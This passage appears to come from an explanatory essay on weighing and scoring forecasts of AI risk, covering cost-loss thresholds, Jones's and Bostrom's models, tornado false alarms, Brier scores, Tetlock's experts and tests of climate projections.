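Weather forecasters have a simple rule for decisions of this kind, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper about an AI weather model, traces to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of protection and e the fraction of the risk that protection removes. People who do nothing have an expected loss of pL. People who protect themselves pay C for certain and still have an expected loss of (1 − e)pL. Protection is worth buying if

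C + (1 − e)pL < pL,

which simplifies to

p > C ÷ (e × L).

The right-hand side is the cost-loss threshold. Suppose a disaster would cost $1,000 billion, and $5 billion of precautions would halve the risk. The threshold is 5 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 1%. If the probability is 2%, the precautions reduce the expected loss by $10 billion, so they are worth their $5 billion cost even though there is a 98% chance that the disaster won't happen.

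| Assumption | C | L | e | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Protection costs ten times as much | 50 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 10% |
| The loss is ten times as large | 5 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Protection removes only a twentieth of the risk | 5 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Protection is both expensive and weak | 50 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 100% (never) |

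Two people who agree that the probability of disaster is 5% can therefore disagree about what to do. When David Sacks says that compulsory testing would leave developers waiting for years, he is arguing that C is large. Someone who expects China to carry on whatever America does is arguing that e is small. Neither argument is about how likely a disaster is, so a better estimate of the probability might not change either person's mind.

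The threshold also depends on what action the alarm is meant to prompt. Independent tests of new models are much cheaper than a worldwide ban on building them, but a ban might remove more of the risk. A 2% chance of disaster could justify only the tests or both measures, depending on how much each costs and how much risk it removes.

Even when a low threshold justifies acting on a small probability, it doesn't justify exaggerating that probability. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a 10% forecast of rain, which only people with thresholds below 10% should act on. Suppose a builder with wet concrete has a threshold of 5% and a family planning a picnic has one of 30%. If the forecaster says 40% to get the builder's attention, the builder covers his concrete, as he would have at 10%, but the family cancels its picnic needlessly. *Every pooling rule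 has its world* (2026), which applies the same model to deciding when to have an answer reviewed before releasing it, makes the general point that the true probability keeps avoidable expense lowest at every threshold at once.

### Can a scientist leave the stakes to somebody else?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid judging the stakes. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where "inductive risk" means the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

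Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. A scientist who tests a vaccine may not know whether doctors will give it to children or vets will give it to animals, and those uses require different standards of safety. If she reports a 99.9% probability that it is safe, each user can apply a suitable threshold.

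Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability, so the problem returns. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. But in 2000 Heather Douglas found a more practical difficulty in studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer could lead to needless regulation, but leaving them out could keep people exposed to a poison. The pathologist has to make that choice before anyone can calculate a probability. People who test AI models face similar choices when they decide whether a misleading answer was deception or a mistake.

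Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth aiming for. Douglas shows that values can influence a scientist's estimate, but the scientist can say how she treated the doubtful cases and what the result would have been if she had treated them differently. Someone who only calls a technology "too dangerous" has combined a probability with a judgement about how bad the outcomes would be, and listeners can't separate the two.

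The chief executive of an AI company does both jobs in Jeffrey's division. Dario Amodei, for example, gives the public a probability of disaster and also decides what Anthropic builds. His company's threshold may be quite different from the public's. Suppose a precaution would cost the company the whole $5 billion from the earlier example, but the company would bear only $50 billion of the $1,000 billion loss. Its threshold is 5 ÷ (0.5 × 50), or 20%, while society's is 1%. At any probability between the two, the precaution is worth taking for society but not for the company. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that selfish actors should be willing to take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should, even when they value their own survival and would die in the disaster.

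An executive can announce a 25% risk and keep building without contradicting himself if he thinks stopping alone would achieve almost nothing. If rivals would build the same systems a few months later, e might be 0.005, and the threshold for stopping alone would be 100%. This is a reasonable defence, but anyone who uses it should support measures that bind all the companies, because e is much larger for those measures. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down fits that reasoning. The public should still want the probability from someone who doesn't have to justify the company's decision.

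### Charles Jones on growth and extinction

If precautions delay AI that would cure diseases or make people much richer, the benefits lost while waiting also belong in C. If including them raised C from 5 to 100 in the original example, the threshold would rise from 1% to 20%. People who are hopeful about AI can use this to argue against precautions without denying the danger.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction such benefits could justify. In his first model, using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times that person's annual consumption. A 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it makes sense to continue.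 If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and people should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risks for illustration.

As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them, and a year of life becomes more valuable by comparison. With the 1% risk, they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. People should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk.

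In Jones's second model, people face the risk of extinction once, when they adopt the AI, instead of every year. The model also allows for AI so productive that consumption becomes infinite, and for medicine that halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
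|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth would justify only a 7.1% risk because people have much less to gain from it than to lose from extinction. When γ is 2 and death counts as 0, Jones's figures put the value of life today at 6 and its ceiling at 7, so infinite consumption adds at most 1 and extinction takes away 6. If the alternative were to stay at today's standard of living forever, the gamble would be worth taking up to a risk of one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring part of the same gain safely, which halves the acceptable risk.

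Longer life changes the answer much more because it has no such ceiling in the model. The years of life that medicine adds can be compared directly with the years that extinction would take away. A hopeful essay about cures therefore makes a better case for taking risks than one about wealth, provided that AI would deliver the cures.

A commenter in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objected that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, since people who don't care much about enormously wonderful futures won't risk much to reach them. That is true, but economists have reasons unrelated to AI for choosing a γ above 1. Jones also points out that if γ is 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, an implication he finds unappealing. I expect most people would agree with him.

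Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones does this and keeps death rates the same, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% (with γ at 2), because extinction would destroy more of what people value. When AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future people would live longer too. Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting or spending on safety would reduce the risk. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than his table suggests.

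### Nick Bostrom's surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) goes much further than Jones. It argues that building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day. Bostrom assumes people now have an average of 40 years left, and superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately, then on these assumptions launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%.

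That 97% is so high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of the 40 they would have without it, the highest acceptable risk would be only 33%. Bostrom also considers waiting for safer AI. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by one percentage point, but about 2.5% of people die in the meantime, so by his formula it is better to launch at once. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by five points, and it is better to wait about nine years, until the risk is roughly 19%.

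His more detailed models, which count only people already alive, usually favour moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing for a few months or years to test it before full deployment. In his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that the best timing overall also depends on other important factors. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expected people to quote the paper as a case for acceleration anyway. The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as largely in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

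Bostrom is right that doing nothing isn't safe for people who are already ill. But a day's delay could cause at most the 170,000 deaths that occur each day, and the real figure depends on how soon AI would prevent them. New medicines have to be tested and manufactured. Some might also arrive without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that waiting longer could make sense in that case. Anyone who says that delay kills should say how many deaths AI would prevent, and by when.

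### Pascal's mugging

If L is large enough, the threshold falls almost to zero. For example, if C is 5, e is 0.5 and L is a quadrillion, people should act on a probability of one in 100 trillion. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later told it as a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with a fantastic reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the reward until even a minute chance that he is honest seems to justify handing over the wallet.

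No one can distinguish a probability that small from one a thousand times smaller. We can also imagine about as easily that the precaution would cause the vast loss. For example, a ban on AI might stop people from building something that would have saved them from a plague. At that scale, we don't know whether the precaution makes the loss more or less likely, so an alarm that depends entirely on a tiny probability of an enormous loss is unwarranted.

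Most warnings about AI don't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an astronomical number of lives. Based on Jones's figures, a typical American would pay about $3,000 to reduce her own chance of dying by 0.03 percentage points. A precaution that removed a tenth of the risk of extinction and cost $3,000 per American, or about $1 trillion in total, would therefore be worth buying if the risk were above 0.3%. This calculation counts only Americans now alive. Someone who believes Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% doesn't need astronomical numbers to justify that precaution. A critic who compares Hubinger's argument to Pascal's mugging should first explain why the true probability is tiny.

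### When every choice is dangerous

The precautionary principle comes in several versions. Under the mild version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The cost-loss threshold is consistent with this version. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

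The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including precautions. Nobody can show that either building advanced AI or banning it is safe, since under a ban people might die of diseases AI would have cured, or a less careful country might build it in secret. People who think the principle gives a clear answer have usually noticed the dangers on only one side.

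Sunstein's objection doesn't affect the cost-loss threshold, which counts the dangers of precaution as part of its cost. But using the threshold requires a probability, and sometimes there is no good estimate. For catastrophes without one, Sunstein was willing to consider maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as long as people also consider what they would give up. Maximin helps little if every option could end in extinction. Bostrom thinks every option could, because people without superintelligence would still face other threats to their survival. If he is right, people have to ask which option makes extinction less likely.

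### Tornado warnings and the boy who cried wolf

Even a warranted alarm may do harm later if people start ignoring alarms. The best evidence on this comes from tornadoes, because American forecasters issue many warnings and soon learn which were false. About three in four are false, but many of those may still have been warranted, because even a 25% chance of a tornado is enough to justify a short time in a shelter.

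Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings proved false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher. Deaths are a more reliable measure than people's memories, but Simmons and Sutter couldn't observe whether the victims had ignored a warning.

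*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), by Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, surveyed people about what they had done after recent tornado warnings, and those in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The results imply that the odds of taking any protective action are roughly 18% lower where the ratio is ten percentage points higher. Yet about 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and the actual ratio didn't predict their ratings. It is hard to see how false alarms that people haven't noticed could make them complacent, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

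A larger study found no such effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act. Most respondents (58%) said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 38% said they would second-guess those warnings. But people may overestimate how sensibly they will behave. Also, the average county had only about 13 warnings in five years, so its false-alarm ratio depended partly on luck, which would make a real effect harder to detect.

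Together, the studies suggest that false alarms may do some harm, but not enough to rule out warnings about improbable events. The cost-loss threshold can take this harm into account. If each false alarm does $5 billion of harm by weakening later responses, as much as the protection itself costs in the original example, the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%. Reducing false alarms can also mean missing more real disasters. Lim and colleagues note that as American forecasters issued fewer false alarms after 2012, the share of tornadoes they detected also fell.

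These numbers may not apply to AI. A tornado warning soon expires, and people in some places hear several a year, while a warning of human extinction may have a deadline ten years away or none at all. Bostrom says one way calls for a pause could backfire is by discrediting the people who gave warnings. A warning can also look false because it led to precautions that worked. But Trainor and colleagues found that many people distinguish a reasonable warning that proved wrong from one given without good cause. A speaker who gives a 10% probability and explains it makes that distinction easier if the disaster never comes.

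## How are dated predictions scored?

Researchers can count false tornado warnings because every warning names a place and a time. Public statements about AI rarely do, so a grader has to interpret them before she can score them, and her interpretations can affect the score more than the calculation does.

### Preparing a speaker's record

The grader should start by collecting all of the speaker's predictions, including forgotten ones. The journalist Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock point out in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that anyone who predicts enough will be right sometimes. Admirers repeat the successes, while critics repeat the failures. If there is too much material to read, a random sample of the speaker's interviews is fairer than a list of highlights.

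Next she needs resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast came true. In May 2025, for example, Dario Amodei warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within one to five years. She might count that as true if the official US unemployment rate reaches 10% in any month up to May 2030. Under that rule, the forecast would count as true even if a recession unrelated to AI caused the rise. She could require that AI be the main cause, but then economists would have to agree on the cause before she could score the forecast. Either rule is defensible, as long as she writes it down before she knows the outcome.

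The grader will have to discard some forecasts at this step. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that they were often too imprecise to grade. Even a precise forecast may depend on figures that are secret or that nobody collected. The grader should report how many forecasts she discarded, since five correct forecasts out of five are less impressive if the speaker made another 95 that were too vague to check.

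She then has to turn words into probabilities. If the speaker called an event "likely", she can use US intelligence analysts' range for the word, 55 to 80%, and score the forecast at both ends. Amodei's "could" has no agreed range. One grader might read it as 20% and another as 60%, so it is better to report scores under several readings, or to report the forecast as unscored.

At least two people should grade each forecast separately, ideally without knowing who made it, and report how often they disagreed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil graded his own 1999 predictions about 2009 and rated 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that outside assessors rated about as many of them false or weakly false as true or weakly true. Kurzweil may have been honest, but he knew what he had meant, and once authors know what happened,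 they tend to remember having meant something closer to it.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most widely used score in 1950. Let p be the probability that the speaker gave, let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and let N be the number of forecasts. Then

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ(p − o)²,

where Σ means adding up the squared differences for all the forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

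Suppose a speaker gives each of ten claims a probability of 90%, and six come true. Her penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each true claim and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each false one. Her score is the average penalty, (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. The table compares this with what she would have scored on the same claims if she had been less confident.

| Probability she gives every claim | Penalty for each of the 6 true claims | Penalty for each of the 4 false claims | Brier score |
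|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

She would have scored better by saying 50% every time, which takes no knowledge. More than half of her claims came true, so she did know something, but her confident tone reduced her accuracy more than her knowledge improved it.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she really believes. If she believes p but states q, her expected penalty is

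p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when q equals p, so her expected penalty is lowest when she reports the probability she believes. Other reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the grader used the absolute difference between p and o instead of the squared difference, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would score better by exaggerating.

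A score means little without a baseline. Always saying 50%, which scores 0.25, is a very weak baseline when the events are rare. If an event happens one time in ten, always saying 10% will score about 0.09. A pundit who scores 0.15 on the same questions beats the 50% baseline, but the public would do better to use the base rate. Statisticians often report a skill score, which is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's. A negative skill score means the forecaster did worse than the baseline. Against the 50% baseline, the speaker with ten claims has a skill score of 1 − 0.33 ÷ 0.25, or −0.32.

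The grader should also report the sample size. If a speaker's 90% claims come true 90% of the time, she will still get eight or fewer right out of ten about a quarter of the time. She will get six or fewer right only about 1% of the time, so the speaker in the example is very probably overconfident, assuming her ten claims are independent. If all ten depend on AI companies continuing to raise money, a single financial crash could make most of them false, and those misses would reflect a single mistake.

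Comparing forecasters on unlikely events takes an especially large sample. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a penalty of 0.0001 and one who gave it 10% gets 0.01, so both look nearly perfect even though their forecasts differ by a factor of ten.

How a scorer converts a forecast's words into probabilities can decide the result. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts, and a later assessment judged about 45% of them accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, concluded that Kahn and Wiener had been grossly overconfident, because he read them as claiming 90 to 95% certainty. That would give them a Brier score between 0.45 and 0.50, which is very poor. If they had meant that each development had about a 50% chance, their score would be 0.25. Karnofsky takes a kinder view, arguing that people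 who predict interesting things often get 40 to 50% of them right and look foolish mainly because they sounded so sure.

### Philip Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasters, starting in the mid-1980s, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He and Gardner put the number of predictions at about 28,000, while WNYC Studios put it at more than 82,000. The two figures probably describe the same data, since the experts gave a probability for each of three possible answers to every question.

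Tetlock might ask experts whether a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75 to 3.25%, or by more. The experts divided ten points among the three outcomes, according to a review of the book, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. He measured their calibration and also their discrimination, meaning how well they gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that didn't. Someone who always gives each outcome a one-in-three chance will be well calibrated if the three are equally common, but will show no discrimination because the forecasts never vary.

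Tetlock compared the experts with several baselines. One, which he called the chimp, gave each outcome an equal chance. The average expert beat it only slightly, and did slightly worse than a simple rule that recent trends would continue. Formal statistical models did best. Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, that record would give a Brier score of 0.25, the same as always saying 50%. If the experts had given the same answers with 70% confidence, they would have scored 0.21.

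Forecasters' style of thinking mattered, while years of experience and special knowledge of the subject made little difference. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms "hedgehogs" for people who explain most things with one big idea and "foxes" for those who combine many smaller ones. Hedgehogs were more likely to call an event certain or impossible, and they said "moreover" where foxes said "however". As a group, hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes did better and sometimes also beat the rule about recent trends. Foxes were also better at changing their minds when events surprised them, revising their beliefs by about 59% of the amount the laws of probability required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

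Hedgehogs can be optimists or pessimists. Tetlock's examples include a "boomster" and an "environmental doomster" who thinks the world is on the edge of apocalypse. His findings are therefore a reason to discount anyone who has one theory and no doubts, but not a reason to prefer optimists to pessimists. He thinks television producers tend to favor such people because a confident guest with a dramatic story is more entertaining than one who thinks that little will probably change.

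The experts had some excuses. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's questions were all hard and offered only sensible answers, which improved the relative score of random guessing. Experts could gain no points for knowing that an economy won't grow by a million per cent next year. They did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, though people who quote the book to mock experts rarely mention this. They were also filling in a survey, probably quickly and with nothing at stake. But none of this explains why they lost to a rule that simply extended the latest trend.

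It is less clear how far the findings apply to forecasts decades ahead. The Long Now Foundation (2007) reported that hedgehogs did worst at long range but occasionally got the most distant predictions right. One would expect this of people who make extreme claims, and it doesn't help anyone tell beforehand which hedgehog will be right. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) revisited judgments that forecasters had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help with long-range forecasts on at least some slow-moving subjects.

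Tetlock also found that detailed scenarios could make forecasts worse. He asked some experts about the chance that Canada would break up, then had them divide the possibilities into many specific stories about elections, referendums and recessions. The probabilities of those stories should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58. The total was 2.09 for the foxes, who found it easiest to imagine how each story might happen. Anyone scoring probabilities from a forecaster's AI scenarios should first check that they add up.

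### Grading predictions without probabilities

Most people who predict technology give no probabilities, so graders have to count hits and misses. In 2022, Karnofsky commissioned Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, to learn whether thoughtful people could foresee technology decades ahead. He chose them because they were the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, famous for their stories rather than their accuracy. This avoided the common mistake of studying only people whose predictions were already known to have come true.

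Arb excluded fiction and searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. Its graders marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to support it. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, leaving out ambiguous | Share correct, counting all | Difficult predictions correct, leaving out ambiguous |
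|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition. That was correct, and hardly obvious during the race to the Moon. But he also expected three-dimensional television in transparent cubes. Heinlein did badly even on a raw count of correct predictions, and several of his successes were easy predictions, such as that nobody would invent time travel.

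Karnofsky concluded that the overall record was fine but admits there is no clear benchmark. A 44% success rate would be excellent if each prediction had a 5% chance of coming true, and poor if each had a 90% chance. Readers should be able to tell which is closer from the difficulty ratings, but the graders made them decades later, when it is hard to forget what happened. Karnofsky disputes at least one rating, for Clarke's 1964 prediction that people would be able to reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. The graders first rated it as difficult and later changed their minds, but Karnofsky still thinks it impressive.

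Most of the predictions Arb scored had no clear date, so its researchers gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. They also left out ambiguous cases, which inflates the scores of small groups of predictions. Asimov got five of six difficult, dated predictions about technology right, or 83%, but that excludes four ambiguous ones. Counting all ten, his score was 50%.

Even identifying the predictions takes judgement. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used a language model to repeat part of Arb's work on a newspaper article by Asimov. Arb had found 14 predictions in the article, and the model found 15. Spicer could match ten of these to Arb's, and the model gave seven of the ten the same score as Arb had. The number of predictions it found varied between 12 and 17 from one run to the next. Spicer also thinks a Brier score would be inappropriate for such predictions.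 He is right, because they don't include probabilities and the scorer would have to invent them.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has kept a record of its own predictions since 2018. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. By 2026, the report had graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate was 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

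This is a better design than Arb's in some ways. The authors wrote checkable predictions with deadlines, and they publish every prediction with a reason for its grade. But they grade themselves, and they can be generous by awarding partial hits. For the 2025 predictions they recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so the success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 45% if each counts as half a hit.

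State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* marks as correct a forecast that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI alignment organisations", citing the $450 million Anthropic raised in May 2023. A grader who regards Anthropic mainly as a maker of commercial chatbots would have marked that forecast wrong. Another forecast was that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway certain elections in 2026. It was graded as partly right before the November results existed. The report explains this openly, but waiting for the results would have been stricter.

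They also reject a coin flip as the baseline, because most of their predictions concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. That's fair, and 48% could be very good. But without probabilities, readers can't tell whether the authors expected to be right half the time or nearly always. The sample is also small enough for luck to matter, since with 69 independent forecasts, a true success rate anywhere from about 36 to 60% could easily produce this result.

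Their most common mistake was predicting events too early. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the American trade war with China. They marked the prediction wrong in 2019, though by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. They defend this strict scoring, and they are right to, because a forecaster who can count every late success as a hit never has to admit a miss.

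### Predictions that change what happens

All this assumes that the forecast has no effect on the event. A weather forecast doesn't affect whether a tornado forms, but companies and governments can act on a warning about AI, and investors can act on a promise.

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that makes itself true, as when a panic ruins a sound bank. Promises about technology can work similarly. If a founder says that his company will build a powerful AI system by 2028, and investors believe him, their money pays for the chips and engineers he needs. His forecast should count as a hit if the system arrives by then, but it is weaker evidence of foresight than a stranger's forecast would be, since he helped to bring the event about. For the same reason, a company that correctly predicts its own release dates has shown that it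 can plan, not that it can predict how those releases will affect jobs.

A warning can prevent the outcome it predicts, because people may act on it. The year 2000 computer problem is the standard example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent several years and, by common estimates, more than $300 billion on repairs. Few serious failures occurred when the date came.

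Some people concluded that the Y2K warnings had been hype, and others that the repairs had worked. Sceptics point to Italy, which started late and spent much less than the United States or Britain but also had little trouble. Defenders reply that such countries depended less on old computers and could use repairs that foreign suppliers had already made. Individual machines provide better evidence than countries, because engineers could set the clock forward on an unrepaired system and see whether it failed, and many did. Engineers also missed some faults. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages in early 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

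The narrow forecast that unrepaired systems would make serious errors was therefore correct. The broader forecasts that banks and power grids would collapse are much harder to defend, because many separate errors don't necessarily cause a collapse. A grader should score the two kinds separately, so that speakers can't use evidence for the first to claim credit for the second.

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is easier to judge, because the precaution ended. That February, OpenAI announced the model, which wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. No great wave of misuse followed. If the delay had prevented the harm, there should have been more harm once the delay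 ended.

OpenAI's warning looks wrong as a forecast of serious harm from GPT-2 itself. The delay may have given other people time to prepare, but they did not have long, and two graduate students had already published their own version of the full model in August. The later lack of harm doesn't settle whether the delay was warranted. OpenAI had admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right, waiting nine months had few downsides, and even a modest chance of harm could have justified the delay. The lack of harm also can't settle the critics' claim that the announcement was a publicity stunt, because that claim was about OpenAI's motives.

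In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for a more specific reason. The model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which could find and repair their own flaws before attackers had similar tools. This implies a conditional forecast that attackers will do a great deal of damage if they get such a model before the repairs are done.

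A grader can check parts of this forecast. Once the owners publish the repairs, outsiders can confirm whether the flaws are real and count how many were repaired before anyone exploited them. They can also watch whether attacks increase when models with the same skill become widely available, and whether organisations that had early access suffer less than similar ones that didn't. If neither happens, the warning was probably exaggerated. A few months with few attacks before such models are widely available would prove very little. The Hugging Face incident doesn't show whether the restriction worked either, because the agents in that attack were OpenAI's.

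Reassuring forecasts can also change events. If people believe that AI developers will solve safety problems on their own, they may stop paying for outside tests that would have caught a fault. The forecast could then help make itself false, and the forecaster should get no more allowance for this than someone whose warning changed events.

### Testing a conditional forecast against the climate

Suppose a speaker says that the chance of some harm is 80% if nobody acts and 10% if people take precautions. People take precautions and no harm follows. A grader can score only the 10% forecast, which gets an excellent 0.01. The more alarming 80% forecast can't be tested, because people did act.

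Climate scientists have found a way to test more of such a forecast. How much the Earth warms depends on physics and on how much carbon dioxide and other gases people emit. A climate model is supposed to get the physics right. Emissions depend on population, technology and politics, which the model's makers can't be expected to foresee, so they choose one or more plausible paths. Their projection is a conditional forecast of how much the Earth will warm if emissions follow a given path.

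Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, against what happened in the years after publication. They first compared predicted and observed temperatures directly. Then they corrected for emissions. The quantity they needed was the change in forcing, meaning the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap, measured in watts per square metre. For both the model and the real world, they calculated

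implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing),

where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is how much the planet would warm by the time carbon dioxide had doubled, whatever path emissions had taken. A projection passed a test if the difference between the model and the observations could plausibly be zero, given the uncertainty in both.

| | Passed after the correction | Failed after the correction | Total |
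|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on temperature alone | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Failed on temperature alone | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 14 | 3 | 17 |

James Hansen's 1988 projection is the most famous of the five that the correction brought into line with observations. He presented it to the US Congress, and the scenario he thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. Critics have cited it ever since as an example of alarmism. But forcing in that scenario rose 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and more halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so his model produced roughly a fifth too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the margin of error. Halocarbons were lower partly because other scientists' warnings had led to a 1987 international treaty to protect the ozone layer, which helped make Hansen's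 forecast look too high.

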